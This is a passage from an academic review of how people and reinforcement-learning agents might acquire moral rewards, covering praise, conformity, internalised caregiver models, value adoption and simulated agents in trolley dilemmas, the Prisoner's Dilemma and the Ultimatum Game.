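If the norm works through a cached value, she has obeyed it because adults used to praise her. Suppose the praise was worth 1.5, so that leaving half has a cached value of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Today she leaves half and nobody praises her, so her reward is only 2. With a learning rate of 0.2, the cached value drops to 3.2. The next time she leaves half, it drops to 2.96, which is less than the value of taking everything (3), and from then on she takes everything.

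If the norm changes the reward itself, obeying it adds 1.5 whether or not anyone is there. Leaving half is worth 3.5 every time, so she never stops.

If the child obeys the first time she is alone and really believes that nobody will find out, fear of a scolding cannot be the reason. Telling a cached value from a reward for complying takes many more such occasions. In ordinary life, people rarely go long without praise or blame, so a cached value could last for years. The lifelong compliance that Sripada and Stich mention is therefore weaker evidence for a reward than it seems.

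### Keeping other people predictable

Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) propose another motive, which is to keep other people's reactions predictable. When people do what others expect, others respond in familiar ways. Unexpected reactions take attention and effort to deal with, and they feel unpleasant. In a learning model, the child's reward would be her payoff minus a penalty for surprise. If she shares, the boy will almost certainly smile. If she keeps the treat, he may cry, hit her, fetch his mother or do nothing. Suppose this uncertainty lowers her reward by 1.5. Keeping the treat is then worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so she shares.

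This proposal explains why people follow norms that are pointless or unkind, since any shared expectation makes others easier to predict. It also explains some of the discomfort of disagreeing with a unanimous jury. But the child finds predictability itself rewarding, and complying is only a means to it. When she is alone with the treat, she has no one's reactions to predict, so this motive gives her no reason to leave half. She might still feel uneasy about breaking a routine, but this should pass as taking everything becomes the new routine.

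The table compares the predictions for the empty room. In the last column, the child has found out that all the other children take the whole treat when they are alone.

| Why she has obeyed so far | First time alone | After many times alone | Once she sees others take everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid a scolding | Takes everything | Takes everything | Takes everything |
| To keep others predictable | Takes everything | Takes everything | Takes everything |
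| Cached value from past praise | Leaves half | Takes everything | No change until she tries it |
| Conformity reward | Leaves half if she thinks others do | Same as the first time | Takes everything |
| Copying | Leaves half if she has seen others do so | Leaves half | Gradually starts taking everything |
| Reward for complying | Leaves half | Leaves half | Leaves half |

Anonymous one-shot games test only the first column and do not rule out the bottom four rows. They also usually have a beneficiary, so the welfare weight could also explain why people comply. To isolate a reward for complying, researchers would have to observe people obeying a useless rule many times while believing they are unobserved, and then let them learn that nobody else obeys it.

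Experiments with time pressure offer some indirect evidence. People who have to decide quickly have less time to think about consequences, so they rely more on cached values. Morris and Cushman cite several studies in which people under time pressure cooperated more, as they would if cooperation were a habit. In other studies, people under time pressure were also readier to retaliate when treated badly, which suggests that they were following norms more closely rather than becoming kinder.

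Morris and Cushman acknowledge that a proper test would vary both the time available and whether the norm is present, and that as of 2018 researchers had often not run one. Cone and Rand came close in 2014 by trying to give some participants a norm of competition. Those participants still cooperated more when they had to hurry. But their average contribution differed by only about one cent out of forty from that of participants given a norm of cooperation, so the attempt to instill a competitive norm had probably failed.

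## How approval, blame and example become internal rewards

If the child leaves half the treat in an empty room because complying is rewarding, something must have made it rewarding. She can hardly have inherited a separate reward for every norm, because norms vary too much between societies. Some process within her lifetime must be able to make a neutral outcome rewarding, and Rigoli describes two candidates. One is conditioned reinforcement, the process that makes coins and friendly faces rewarding. The other is imitative incentive learning, in which a person adopts a goal that she sees somebody else pursuing.

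### Working for a cue after the food has lost its appeal

Rats that have often seen a visual cue just before food will press a lever that produces only the cue. They may find the cue rewarding in itself, or they may expect food to follow. Parkinson and colleagues, whose experiment Rigoli describes, used a devaluation test to distinguish these explanations. They first showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water. They then gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill and puts them off what they have just drunk. When the rats were later able to press a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water, they still pressed it.

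The usual update rule can explain this. Suppose sugar water is worth 3 to a rat and the learning rate is 0.2. After five pairings, the cue has a cached value of 2.02. The illness makes sugar water worthless, but the rat never sees the cue followed by the drink it now dislikes, so the cue keeps its value. A rat that valued the cue only as a sign of sugar water would not have pressed the lever.

Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself, and that a cached value can enter the reward function that a model-based learner uses for planning. But the cue may still have owed part of its value to the food. Robert Rescorla taught rats that a cue came before food, and then, without food, that a tone came before the cue. After he devalued the food, the rats stopped responding to the cue but still responded to the tone. So a value two steps removed from food seems to depend on it less than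 a value one step removed. Nobody has tested whether rats would press a lever to hear such a tone.

Conditioned reinforcers fade without the original reward, but the loss may not be permanent. In experiments on conditioned responses, a response that had disappeared in one cage returned when researchers moved the animal to another, or after some time had passed. Rigoli says whether conditioned reinforcers return in the same way is an open question. People form most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence, and largely keep them as adults. If these values began as conditioned reinforcers, either people keep receiving the original rewards or something else prevents the values from fading.

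### From praised acts to generosity

The animal experiments use lights and tones, whereas people value abstract things such as being generous. A child learns about generosity through specific acts, such as when her father smiles because she shared a treat with another child, lent him a crayon or let him go first on the swing. Rigoli suggests that the brain may look for what the praised acts have in common and make that rewarding too. In his example, social approval teaches someone to value religious services, traditional clothes and submission to their parents. They may then infer that the underlying goal is respect for tradition, and pursue it in situations where nobody has ever praised them. Rigoli stresses that this is speculation and that it isn't clear how the abstraction would work.

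One difficulty is that the same acts fit several abstractions. Everything the child does for the boy is generous, but it also pleases her father and stops the boy complaining. To find out which of these she has come to value, researchers would need a case where they conflict, such as when her father would rather she finished her own food. They would also need to know whether she stays generous, in ways he never praised, once his approval no longer matters to her.

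The range of situations in which praise occurs may also matter. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that money, school grades and phrases such as "This is very good" are especially rewarding because they accompany many kinds of reward. Experiments have given this idea modest support at best. Rigoli has proposed that the number of settings matters instead. If so, a child praised for sharing at home, at school and at her grandparents' house should come to find sharing more rewarding than a child praised for it only at home. This proposal still needs a systematic test.

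### Taking over other people's ends

Albert Bandura and his colleagues (1961) showed children an adult attacking a doll. The adult received no reward or punishment, yet these children were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who had seen no adult. Two common explanations are that people copy movements automatically and that they imitate someone to bond with that person. Rigoli thinks some cases fit neither explanation, because people can reach the other person's goal by different movements, and sometimes do so when they are alone. He suggests that they infer what the other person wanted and begin to want it too. The children in Bandura's study may have inferred that the adult wanted to damage the doll, and adopted that goal themselves.

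Suppose the child watches an older girl carry a treat across the room to the boy. If the child copies only the movement, she will carry things across rooms. If she has adopted the girl's goal, she might roll the treat to him or ask an adult to give him one. Adopting goals this way can teach cruelty as easily as kindness, as a conformity reward can, but it needs only one example rather than a majority.

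Most of the evidence that example creates internal rewards has another explanation. In one experiment, reading about someone who wanted to earn money led participants to pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it. The story evidently activated an existing goal rather than creating a new one. In another, participants came to favour a symbol after watching a partner choose it. But both symbols could win money, so participants may have treated the partner's choice as a tip about which to choose.

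Rigoli finds the best evidence in studies of plastic discs, including one by Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008). Children aged three to five received a disc for each correct response in a task, and at first the discs did not improve their performance. After the children saw others receive discs, without being able to see what those others were doing, the discs did improve their performance. Since the children had never experienced discs together with any other reward, Rigoli concludes that getting discs had become an end in itself. But a child who sees an adult handing discs to her classmates might assume that they are a sign of success, or that they could be exchanged for something later. Researchers could test this by telling the children that the discs were useless and that no adult cared who had them.

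### Learning to supply one's own praise

Praise stops when the person who gives it leaves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that children learn to predict their caregiver's praise and then use the prediction to reward themselves. With the symbols changed to fit the earlier examples, the learner's reward is

r = m + P·s + (1 − P)·ŝ

Here m is the reward from the environment, and s is the caregiver's praise or blame as one number. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent. ŝ is the internal model's prediction of the praise or blame the caregiver would have given.

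While the caregiver is present, the learner uses each social reward to adjust its behaviour and to train an internal model, a neural network that predicts the social reward from the situation and the action. After the caregiver leaves, the learner continues to adjust its behaviour using the rewards that the model predicts.

In the empty room, taking the whole treat is worth 3 to the child, leaving half is worth 2, and her father's praise for leaving half used to add 1.5. Suppose her internal model's prediction of the praise starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards 1.5 each time he praises her. After four occasions it is 0.89. If her father goes away at that point, leaving half is worth 2.89, so she takes everything. After five occasions the prediction is 1.01, which makes leaving half worth 3.01, so she leaves half for as long as she is alone. Unlike a cached value, this reward doesn't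 fade, because the absence of praise is never counted as a reward of 0.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested the idea with simulated learners on a grid of 25 squares. Each step forward reduced a learner's reward by 0.045, and the caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square. The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds of up to 20 steps each. Learners without an internal model soon stopped going to the green square, while learners with one did as well as those whose caregiver had stayed.

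The first group was right to stop, because without the caregiver the green square brought no reward and moving still carried a penalty. The learners with an internal model continued because Rong and Kleiman-Weiner designed the model to keep its predictions when the caregiver was away. The simulation shows that this mechanism could sustain behaviour in children, but it does not show whether children have it.

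The internal model also helped learners cope with harder grids. They trained with one obstacle while the caregiver was present, then spent another 6,000 rounds in grids with five obstacles and no caregiver. They did better than learners that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and not significantly worse than learners that still received the caregiver's rewards. The internal model can guide a learner where the old routes no longer work because it only has to recognise which single move deserves a reward, while finding a new route takes a whole series of correct moves.

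In another simulation, a boulder blocked a second player's path, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when that player reached its goal. After the caregiver left, 2,400 rounds in, learners with an internal model kept moving the boulder out of the way, while those without one stopped. By then, the other player's success was rewarding to the learners with an internal model, much as it would be with a positive welfare weight. But they had acquired this reward only because the caregiver rewarded helping. A caregiver who rewarded obstruction would presumably have produced learners that kept obstructing.

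Internalisation can also fail. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the usual data, it gave inconsistent rewards. After the caregiver left, the learners earned more and more internal reward but reached the green square less often. Some moved in loops that the internal model mistakenly rewarded. Similarly, a child given little guidance might learn that saying sorry deserves approval, and keep apologising without changing anything else.

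Each doubling of the number of social rewards reduced the internal model's error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the benefit of one more social reward is less than the burden of providing it.

The equation also implies that a silent caregiver would have a different effect from an absent one. If the child's father stands beside her and says nothing when she leaves half, P is 1 and s is 0, so her internal model learns to predict no praise. A few weeks of this could undo what she had learned from his earlier praise, whereas years of his absence would not.

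### Praise as a message

A learner who treats praise only as a reward can exploit it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner cite research by Mark Ho and colleagues (2017, 2019), who found that people who teach with rewards and punishments are usually trying to communicate. One sign of this is that teachers may praise the correction of a mistake more strongly than they blamed the mistake. Suppose the child snatches the boy's toy and her father frowns, a reward of −1. She gives it back and he is delighted, a reward of 2. He would have said nothing if she had never touched the toy, so she gains 1 by snatching and returning it and 0 by leaving it alone.

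| What she does | Her father's reactions | Total reward, with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the toy alone | None | 0 |
| Snatches it and gives it back | −1, then 2 | 0.80 |
| Does this twice | −1, 2, −1, 2 | 1.45 |

If a child's only reward were her father's reactions, she would keep snatching the toy and giving it back to earn his praise. He could prevent this by keeping his praise for returning the toy small enough that she gained nothing overall from snatching and returning it. Most parents don't calculate this, because they expect a child to understand what they mean.

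A child who takes her father's reactions as messages can work out what he wants. If he frowns when she snatches a toy from a boy and is delighted when the boy gets it back, he probably wants the boy to have it. The boy already had the toy before she snatched it, so she has no reason to start a cycle of snatching and returning it.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their model lacks this kind of understanding. They point out that a caregiver might naturally praise the learner for moving the boulder, since the learner's part is then finished. But their learner would conclude that moving boulders is the goal, and might move them when nobody needed to get past. To learn the right reward from praise, a learner has to distinguish actions the caregiver values for their own sake from actions that are useful for something else.

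Learners also have to interpret blame. *What people learn from punishment* described hypothetical punishments in unfamiliar societies to participants and varied what they believed beforehand. It proposes that observers use a punishment to judge both how wrong the act was and what motivated the punisher. A child who thinks her father is scolding her because he has had a bad day would therefore learn less about right and wrong than one who thinks he is being fair. In the simple update rule, a scolding worth −2 has the same effect either way.

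Praise can be both informative and pleasant, so the findings by Ho and colleagues don't rule out an approval reward. Understanding her father's message also doesn't give the child a reason to act on it, since she could know exactly what he wants and care only about the treat.

### Inferring what others value and adopting it

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, treat finding out what other people value and coming to share it as separate steps. In their model, a person has a welfare weight for every other person. With simplified symbols, the weight for person j is

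w_j = a_j + Σ_k ω_k·f_k(j)

The number a_j represents a personal attachment to person j, such as love for a friend. Each k is a kind of relationship, such as being a relative, belonging to the same group or having a history of mutual help. One kind applies to all people. The function f_k(j) is 1 if the relationship applies to person j and 0 if it doesn't, and ω_k is the moral weight of that relationship.

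For example, suppose the child's mother gives a weight of 0.5 to relatives, 0.2 to members of her community and 0.1 to people in general. The weights add up, so her brother, who belongs to all three groups, gets 0.8, a neighbour gets 0.3 and a foreign stranger gets 0.1. If the child learns the three weights, she can predict how her mother would treat a cousin neither of them has met.

The child can infer these weights from what her mother does. Suppose she thinks her mother is equally likely to give strangers a weight of 0.8 or 0.1, then sees her mother give up 1 so that a stranger gains 2. With a weight of 0.8, giving is worth 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 more to her mother than not giving, and under a standard rule for imperfect choices her mother would give about 65 per cent of the time. With a weight of 0.1, giving is worth 0.8 less, and her mother would give about 31 per cent of the time. After one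 gift, the child should put the probability of the higher weight at 0.65/(0.65 + 0.31), or about 68 per cent. After three such gifts, she should put it at about 90 per cent.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people. A learner in it saw up to 2,000 decisions, mostly by her relatives and her own group. She could soon estimate well how they weighted different relationships, but remained much less certain about outsiders. She also assumed that members of a group tend to have similar values, which let her learn about one person from the behaviour of others.

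The learner adopts values through what Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call external alignment. She wants her moral weights to resemble those of the people she cares about, and the more she cares about someone, the more that person's weights count. Suppose she cares three times as much about her mother as about a neighbour. If her mother's moral weight for strangers is 0.2 and the neighbour's is 0.6, her own will be (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6)/4 = 0.3. Her new weights may then lead her to care about more people, whose values she also begins to absorb. In the simulations, learners with a strong attachment to their caregiver ended up with nearly the caregiver's values, and those with a weaker attachment moved towards their group's average.

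Magid and Schulz (2017) make a related proposal, which they call moral alchemy. They propose that caring for someone involves valuing what that person values, so something morally neutral can take on moral weight. A child might come to feel that throwing away bread is wrong because it would distress her grandmother.

External alignment spreads values that somebody already has, but it cannot explain how a society comes to value people nobody valued before. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add internal alignment, in which the learner adjusts her moral weights to fit her attachments. They give the example of Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the racial values he grew up with. He could reduce the conflict by giving more weight to people in general. In the simulations, learners who became attached to an outsider gave more weight to broader relationships,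 and those who came to hate someone narrowed their concern.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that a person can remove the conflict in other ways. Huck could decide that Jim is an exception or let the friendship cool. The theory therefore cannot predict moral change from an attachment alone. The model also assumes both kinds of alignment, so the simulations show what would follow if people had them. Experiments are needed to establish whether people adopt the values they infer.

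### How readily adults pick up another person's values

In *Learning moral values* (FeldmanHall, Otto and Phelps, 2018), participants responded to unfair divisions of money, first for themselves and then on behalf of another person, with feedback about that person's preferences. When they decided for themselves again, those who had learned about someone keen on punishment punished more than before.

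People rarely object to unfairness that benefits them, so an aversion to it should be harder to teach. The experiments in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The 200 participants in the first experiment responded to offers for themselves, then for a "Teacher", then for themselves again. After each decision for the Teacher, they saw what the Teacher would have preferred. One Teacher rejected only offers that gave the Teacher too little, while the other also rejected offers that gave the Teacher too much.

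Participants with the second Teacher became more willing to reject offers that favoured themselves. When the proposer offered them 90 per cent of the money, their rejection rate rose by about 15 percentage points more than it did for participants with the first Teacher, and for offers of 70 per cent the difference was about 10 points. They also came to rate these offers as less fair.

The researchers then asked whether participants had learned separate responses to particular offers or a general dislike of inequality. Fehr and Schmidt's formula subtracts a penalty, A, for each unit by which a person is ahead. Accepting 70 when the proposer keeps 30 is worth 70 − 40A, so a Teacher who rejects this offer must have an A above 1.75. Accepting 90 when the proposer keeps 10 is worth 90 − 80A, which is negative if A is above 1.125. A learner who infers the Teacher's A from the rejected 70 per cent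 offer can therefore predict that the Teacher would also reject the 90 per cent offer, while a learner who stores a separate value for each offer cannot make this prediction.

In the second experiment, participants received no feedback about the most unequal offers. Those whose Teacher disliked being ahead still became more willing to reject 90 per cent of the money, by about 12 percentage points relative to the other group. In both experiments, a model that inferred the Teacher's attitude to inequality fitted participants' choices better than ordinary reinforcement learning, even a version that could generalise between similar offers.

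But both Teachers had preferences. The first Teacher accepted advantageous offers, so participants in that group may have learned not to reject them. This could explain some of the difference between the groups. The researchers say a stricter comparison would use a Teacher with no preference or no feedback at all.

Rigoli also objects that participants in earlier experiments of this kind, including the one by FeldmanHall and colleagues, may not have adopted the other person's ends. The other person's agreement with a decision could have rewarded participants for making it, and they might then have kept making it when deciding for themselves. The second inequality experiment makes this explanation less likely, because participants changed their response to offers that had received no feedback. But approval could also have rewarded them for following a general policy of rejecting unequal offers.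 Rigoli recommends experiments in which participants only watch.

*How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* (Yu, Siegel and colleagues, 2021) examined trade-offs between money for oneself and electric shocks for a stranger. The 68 participants first made their own choices, then predicted 50 decisions by a peer, finding out each time whether they were right. They then made their own choices again. One peer would give up as much as £4 to spare the stranger a shock, and the other no more than 25p. Participants knew that the researchers would carry out one of their choices.

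Yu and colleagues described each person's preference by a number κ, which sets the price of a shock at κ/(1 − κ). This price is another way to express a welfare weight. Among participants who predicted the considerate peer, κ rose on average from 0.44 to 0.52, which raised the price by 38 per cent, from about 79p to £1.08. Among those who predicted the selfish peer, κ fell from 0.50 to 0.41, which lowered the price by 31 per cent. Participants seemed more aware of the considerate peer's influence than of the selfish peer's.

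Participants could have shown these changes simply by copying the peer, without valuing the outcomes differently. Yu and colleagues used choices and response times to distinguish the two explanations. Copying would give participants an initial bias toward the harmful or the helpful option, regardless of how much money and pain were at stake, while a change in values would alter how much each extra pound or shock mattered to them. Yu and colleagues found changes in values that were independent of any initial bias. In Mauter and Liljeholm's gambling experiment, by contrast, copying explained conformity better than reward did.

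All the experiments tested participants soon after they had learned about the other person, so it is unclear how long the changes would last. Participants may also have learned what other people consider acceptable. Someone who discovers that a peer will hurt a stranger for 25p might feel freer to be selfish, without caring any less about the stranger.

### Imagining being thought well of

Steven Byrnes, who proposed the sympathy reward, also proposes an inborn approval reward, which he thinks underlies much of people's pride, status-seeking and norm-following. It depends on reactions closely related to sympathy. If a child likes her father and believes he is pleased with her, she receives a positive reward, and if she believes he is ashamed of her, the reward is negative.

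A simple version multiplies how much she likes or admires someone by how warmly she thinks that person feels about her. If these are 0.5 and 3 for her father, his approval adds 1.5 to her reward, so she gets 3.5 for leaving half the treat and 3 for taking all of it. Approval from a stranger she neither likes nor admires would add 0. Approval from a room full of such strangers would also add 0, whereas a conformity reward would grow with their number.

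Thoughts can trigger the reward, so her father doesn't have to be in the room. She can imagine how pleased or disappointed he would be. Imagined approval can then make other things rewarding through conditioned reinforcement. If she regularly thinks of his approval when she leaves half, leaving half may become pleasant even when she doesn't think of him.

What the child learns from approval depends on what the imagined father knows. If she takes everything and tells her real father that she left half, he will praise her. This praise is rewarding if she imagines him believing the lie, so she learns to look generous. If she imagines him knowing the truth, she learns to be generous. Byrnes's theory needs to explain whether people tend to imagine someone who is deceived or someone who knows the truth, because a person rewarded for seeming good would behave very differently in private from one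 rewarded for being good.

The four explanations give different predictions for her generosity when her relationship with her father changes. The table covers the case where he was the only person who ever praised her for leaving half.

| Source of the reward | He goes away | He stays but never reacts | She hears that he now thinks sharing is foolish | She stops admiring him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
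| Conditioned reinforcement | Fades | Fades | No change at first | No change at first |
| Internal model of his praise | Persists | Fades | No change until he reacts differently | No change |
| Values adopted from him | Persist | Persist | Shift towards his new view | Shift towards other people's values |
| Approval reward | Persists if she imagines his approval | Depends on what she thinks he feels | Falls at once | Fades |

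Of the four, only conditioned reinforcement predicts that her generosity will fade if her father dies while she still admires him. The other three are consistent with her leaving half for the rest of her life, so if she kept doing it after his death, we couldn't tell which of them was responsible.

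## Artificial agents trained with moral rewards

A programmer who trains an artificial agent writes its reward function and so knows exactly what it contains, whereas a psychologist who sees a child share can only infer what the child finds rewarding. Because the agent still has to learn how to act, the programmer can check whether a proposed moral reward produces moral behaviour.

### Trolley problems on a grid

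In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained agents with and without a moral reward on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill people unless somebody intervenes. The agent is a robot on a grid. Its task reward is −1 for each step, +100 for reaching a goal square and −100 for coming to harm, regardless of what happens to anyone else.

Rosen and colleagues wrote 98 moral dilemmas for a robot and judged its choices by ranked lists of norms. In one dilemma, a trolley kills five people if the robot does nothing. If the robot pulls a lever, the trolley kills three people on another track instead. If it pushes a bystander in front of the trolley, only the bystander dies. One norm is to minimise deaths, and the robot's score is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five. Another norm forbids harming anyone by pushing, and the robot scores 1 for obeying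 and 0 for pushing. The top-ranked norm gets a weight of 200 and the other a weight of 1, and the overall score is the weighted average.

| What the robot does | Deaths | Score if "don't push" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pulls the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Pushes the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The weights are so unequal because even a small improvement on the first norm has to outweigh everything below it. As a result, when "don't push" ranks first, letting two more people die lowers the score by only 0.002, and a robot could get a nearly perfect score without learning to save anyone.

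One agent learned from the task reward alone, and another learned from the task reward minus a multiple of a moral cost, which rises when the robot violates a norm. Rosen and colleagues report average scores for 14 combinations of dilemma and ranking, and the agent with the moral cost scored highest in all of them. The agent with only the task reward was good at protecting itself but often let people die, and in 12 of the 14 combinations it did worse than a robot that moved at random.

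The difference between the two agents' scores can mislead. In one type of dilemma, where the robot could sacrifice itself, the agent with the moral cost scored 0.996 and the agent without it 0.192, but a robot acting at random scored 0.955. The moral cost had mainly prevented the harm caused by pursuing the task single-mindedly. Rosen and colleagues also derived the moral cost and the score from the same norms, so the agent trained on something very close to its test. Its success shows that an agent can learn from this kind of reward, but not that the norms reflect what people care about.

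### Five moral rewards in a repeated game

The effect of a moral reward is easier to trace when each agent has only one. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) designed five moral agents and a selfish one, and had them play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 2. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the defector gets 4. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, as sharing did in Dridi and Akçay's version of the game.

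With x for the agent's payoff and y for its opponent's, the rewards are:

- Selfish: r = x
- Utilitarian: r = x + y
- Deontological: r = −5 if the agent defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise
- Virtue-equality: r = 1 − |x − y|/(x + y)
- Virtue-kindness: r = 5 if the agent cooperates, and 0 otherwise
- Virtue-mixed: r = 0.5·(1 − |x − y|/(x + y)) + 0.5·k, where k is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 otherwise

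The names refer to traditions in moral philosophy. Deontologists put duties first, and virtue ethicists good character. Most of these rewards are familiar from models of human motivation. The Utilitarian agent has a welfare weight of 1. The Deontological agent's reward for complying with a norm takes the form of a penalty for breaking it. Virtue-kindness is a warm-glow reward for cooperating.

Tennant and colleagues call the moral rewards intrinsic in the machine-learning sense. The rewards are also intrinsic in the stronger sense, because the program assigns them directly.

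Suppose the opponent cooperated in the previous round. The table shows each agent's reward for the next one.

| Agent | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the opponent cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Virtue-equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
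| Virtue-mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The Selfish agent gains 1 by defecting and the Utilitarian agent gains 1 by cooperating, whatever the opponent does. The Virtue-equality agent does best by matching its opponent's move.

Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times. The agents chose at random to begin with, then relied more and more on what they had learned. By the end, they behaved as follows:

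| Pairing | Result |
|---|---|
| Any two of Utilitarian, Deontological, Virtue-kindness and Virtue-mixed | Both always cooperated |
| Selfish with any of those four | The Selfish agent always exploited the other |
| Selfish with Selfish | Both defected |
| Selfish with Virtue-equality | Both always defected |
| Virtue-equality with Virtue-equality | Both defected in half the runs |
| Virtue-equality with any of the four cooperative agents | Virtue-equality exploited the other in 15 to 20 per cent of runs |

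Most of this follows from the reward formulas. A Utilitarian agent that faces a defector gets a reward of 5 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so it keeps cooperating even though its own payoff is 1 instead of 2. Reducing its welfare weight from 1 to 0.6 wouldn't stop the defector from exploiting it, because the threshold for cooperating with a defector is also 0.5. Its reward would have to depend on how the opponent behaves, as people's concern for others often does.

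The Deontological agent's reward does depend on the opponent's previous move, so it is surprising that the agent is defenceless against a Selfish opponent. After an opponent defects, the agent gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects, and it can avoid every later penalty by cooperating after the opponent cooperates. The two actions therefore have equal value, and the agent probably cooperates with a Selfish opponent because of how the program breaks ties. A person who followed the same norm could stop cooperating with a cheat without any loss.

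The Virtue-equality agent gets the same reward for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation, because both give the two players equal payoffs. Two such agents that happen to settle on defecting therefore have no incentive to change. The agent also exploits cooperative partners, even though that outcome earns it only 0.4. Tennant and colleagues found that it did this because it had not finished learning, and in longer runs it slowly became cooperative.

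The Virtue-mixed agent gives equality and kindness equal weight, but it behaved almost exactly like the Virtue-kindness agent. Against a defector, it gets a reward of 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, so kindness outweighs equality. On immediate rewards alone, defecting would be better only if equality had a weight above 0.625. Tennant and colleagues found that only very high weights on equality made the agent more defensive.

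The deontological and virtue-based agents are both unrealistic in that their own payoff matters to them only as part of a comparison. Unlike a child with a treat, they never have to resist temptation. Tennant and colleagues suggest that rewards combining selfish and moral aims might produce agents that are harder to exploit.

### Earlier social rewards

Earlier agents had social rewards that were less closely modelled on moral theories. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues gave learning agents an aversion to inequality based on Fehr and Schmidt's formula. This helped groups cooperate, but Tennant and colleagues note that such agents could be exploited when they met other kinds of agents.

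In 2019, Jaques and colleagues instead rewarded agents for influencing others. An agent received more reward the more its action changed what another agent would otherwise have done. This can promote cooperation, since an agent can gain influence by sending signals that others find worth following. The reward is intrinsic and social but not moral, since a child with this reward would enjoy making another child laugh or cry equally if both changed his behaviour by the same amount.

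### Trading profit against fairness

In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave agents both a selfish and a moral aim. The agents played the Ultimatum Game repeatedly in fixed roles. The proposer offered 30, 50 or 80 per cent of a sum, and the responder chose one of the same three amounts as the least it would accept.

Each agent learned two values for every action, one from its payoffs and one from a fairness reward, which it received whenever both players ended up with the same amount. It then chose by a weighted sum:

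Q = (1 − ω)·Q_P + ω·Q_F

Q_P is the value learned from payoffs, Q_F is the value learned from fairness, and ω is the weight on fairness. Fornari and colleagues found a similar separation in people.

When ω was 0, so that only payoffs counted, proposers offered half about 85 per cent of the time, and responders insisted on half about as often. Agents rewarded only with payoffs can evidently learn to be fair, presumably because responders that refuse low offers make them unprofitable. With more weight on fairness, proposers learned to offer half nearly every time.

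With the fairness reward set at 0.2, most responders insisted on half when ω was 0.2, most would accept 30 per cent when ω was 0.5, and most again insisted on half when ω was 0.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute this reversal to competition between the two aims.

For example, an agent that accepts a low offer of 30 per cent gets a payoff of 0.3 and no fairness reward. If it refuses, it gets no payoff but earns a fairness reward of 0.2, because both players getting nothing counts as fair.

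| Weight on fairness (ω) | Weighted reward for accepting | Weighted reward for refusing | What most responders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | To insist on half |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | To accept 30 per cent |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.16 | To insist on half |

At a weight of 0.2, refusing a low offer reduces the responder's reward in the short run, so any benefit must come from its effect on later offers. At 0.5, proposers offer half because they find fairness rewarding, so a responder no longer needs to threaten refusal and does better to accept an occasional low offer. At 0.8, refusing is more rewarding in itself. If this reading is right, responders insist on half for instrumental reasons at 0.2 and for intrinsic reasons at 0.8.

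When the simulation rewarded only fairness, responders chose each of the three minimum amounts about equally often, including 80 per cent, which made them refuse an equal split. Refusing did not reduce their reward, because it was the same whether both players got nothing or each got half. As with the Virtue-equality agent, a reward for equality must be combined with another reward to favour outcomes that are good for anyone.

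In 2020, the philosopher Julia Haas proposed training agents to make this kind of trade-off. She described a "moral gridworld", a simple simulated environment in which an agent learns to balance monetary profit against fair dealing in the Ultimatum Game. Her proposal was theoretical and she did not report results from a trained agent, so the simulation by Zhang and colleagues is the closest available test, although it has no grid. Haas also described the gridworld in a conference abstract, *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, which argues that researchers could use reinforcement learning to study human moral thinking and then use the results to design machines.

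Haas acknowledges that the Ultimatum Game tracks fairness without explaining it. An agent that made the same offers as people would meet her benchmark, but possibly for different reasons. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022), for example, agents learned to adapt their behaviour to the emotional state of a simulated responder. Someone who wants only money could make the same adjustment, since an angry responder is more likely to refuse.

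### From artificial agents to people

Four of the agents designed by Tennant and colleagues learned to cooperate with one another, and an observer who saw only their moves could not have told them apart. Each of the four rewards is therefore sufficient for cooperation with a similar partner, but a person's cooperation does not show that the person has any of them. Zhang and colleagues' agents were mostly fair even though they were trained only on payoffs, which further weakens the inference from behavior to a moral reward.

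Selfish agents often cooperate in the Stag Hunt, where an agent does best by cooperating with a partner that also cooperates, but does badly by cooperating alone. They reached mutual cooperation with the four cooperative agents in more than 55 per cent of runs, but never did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

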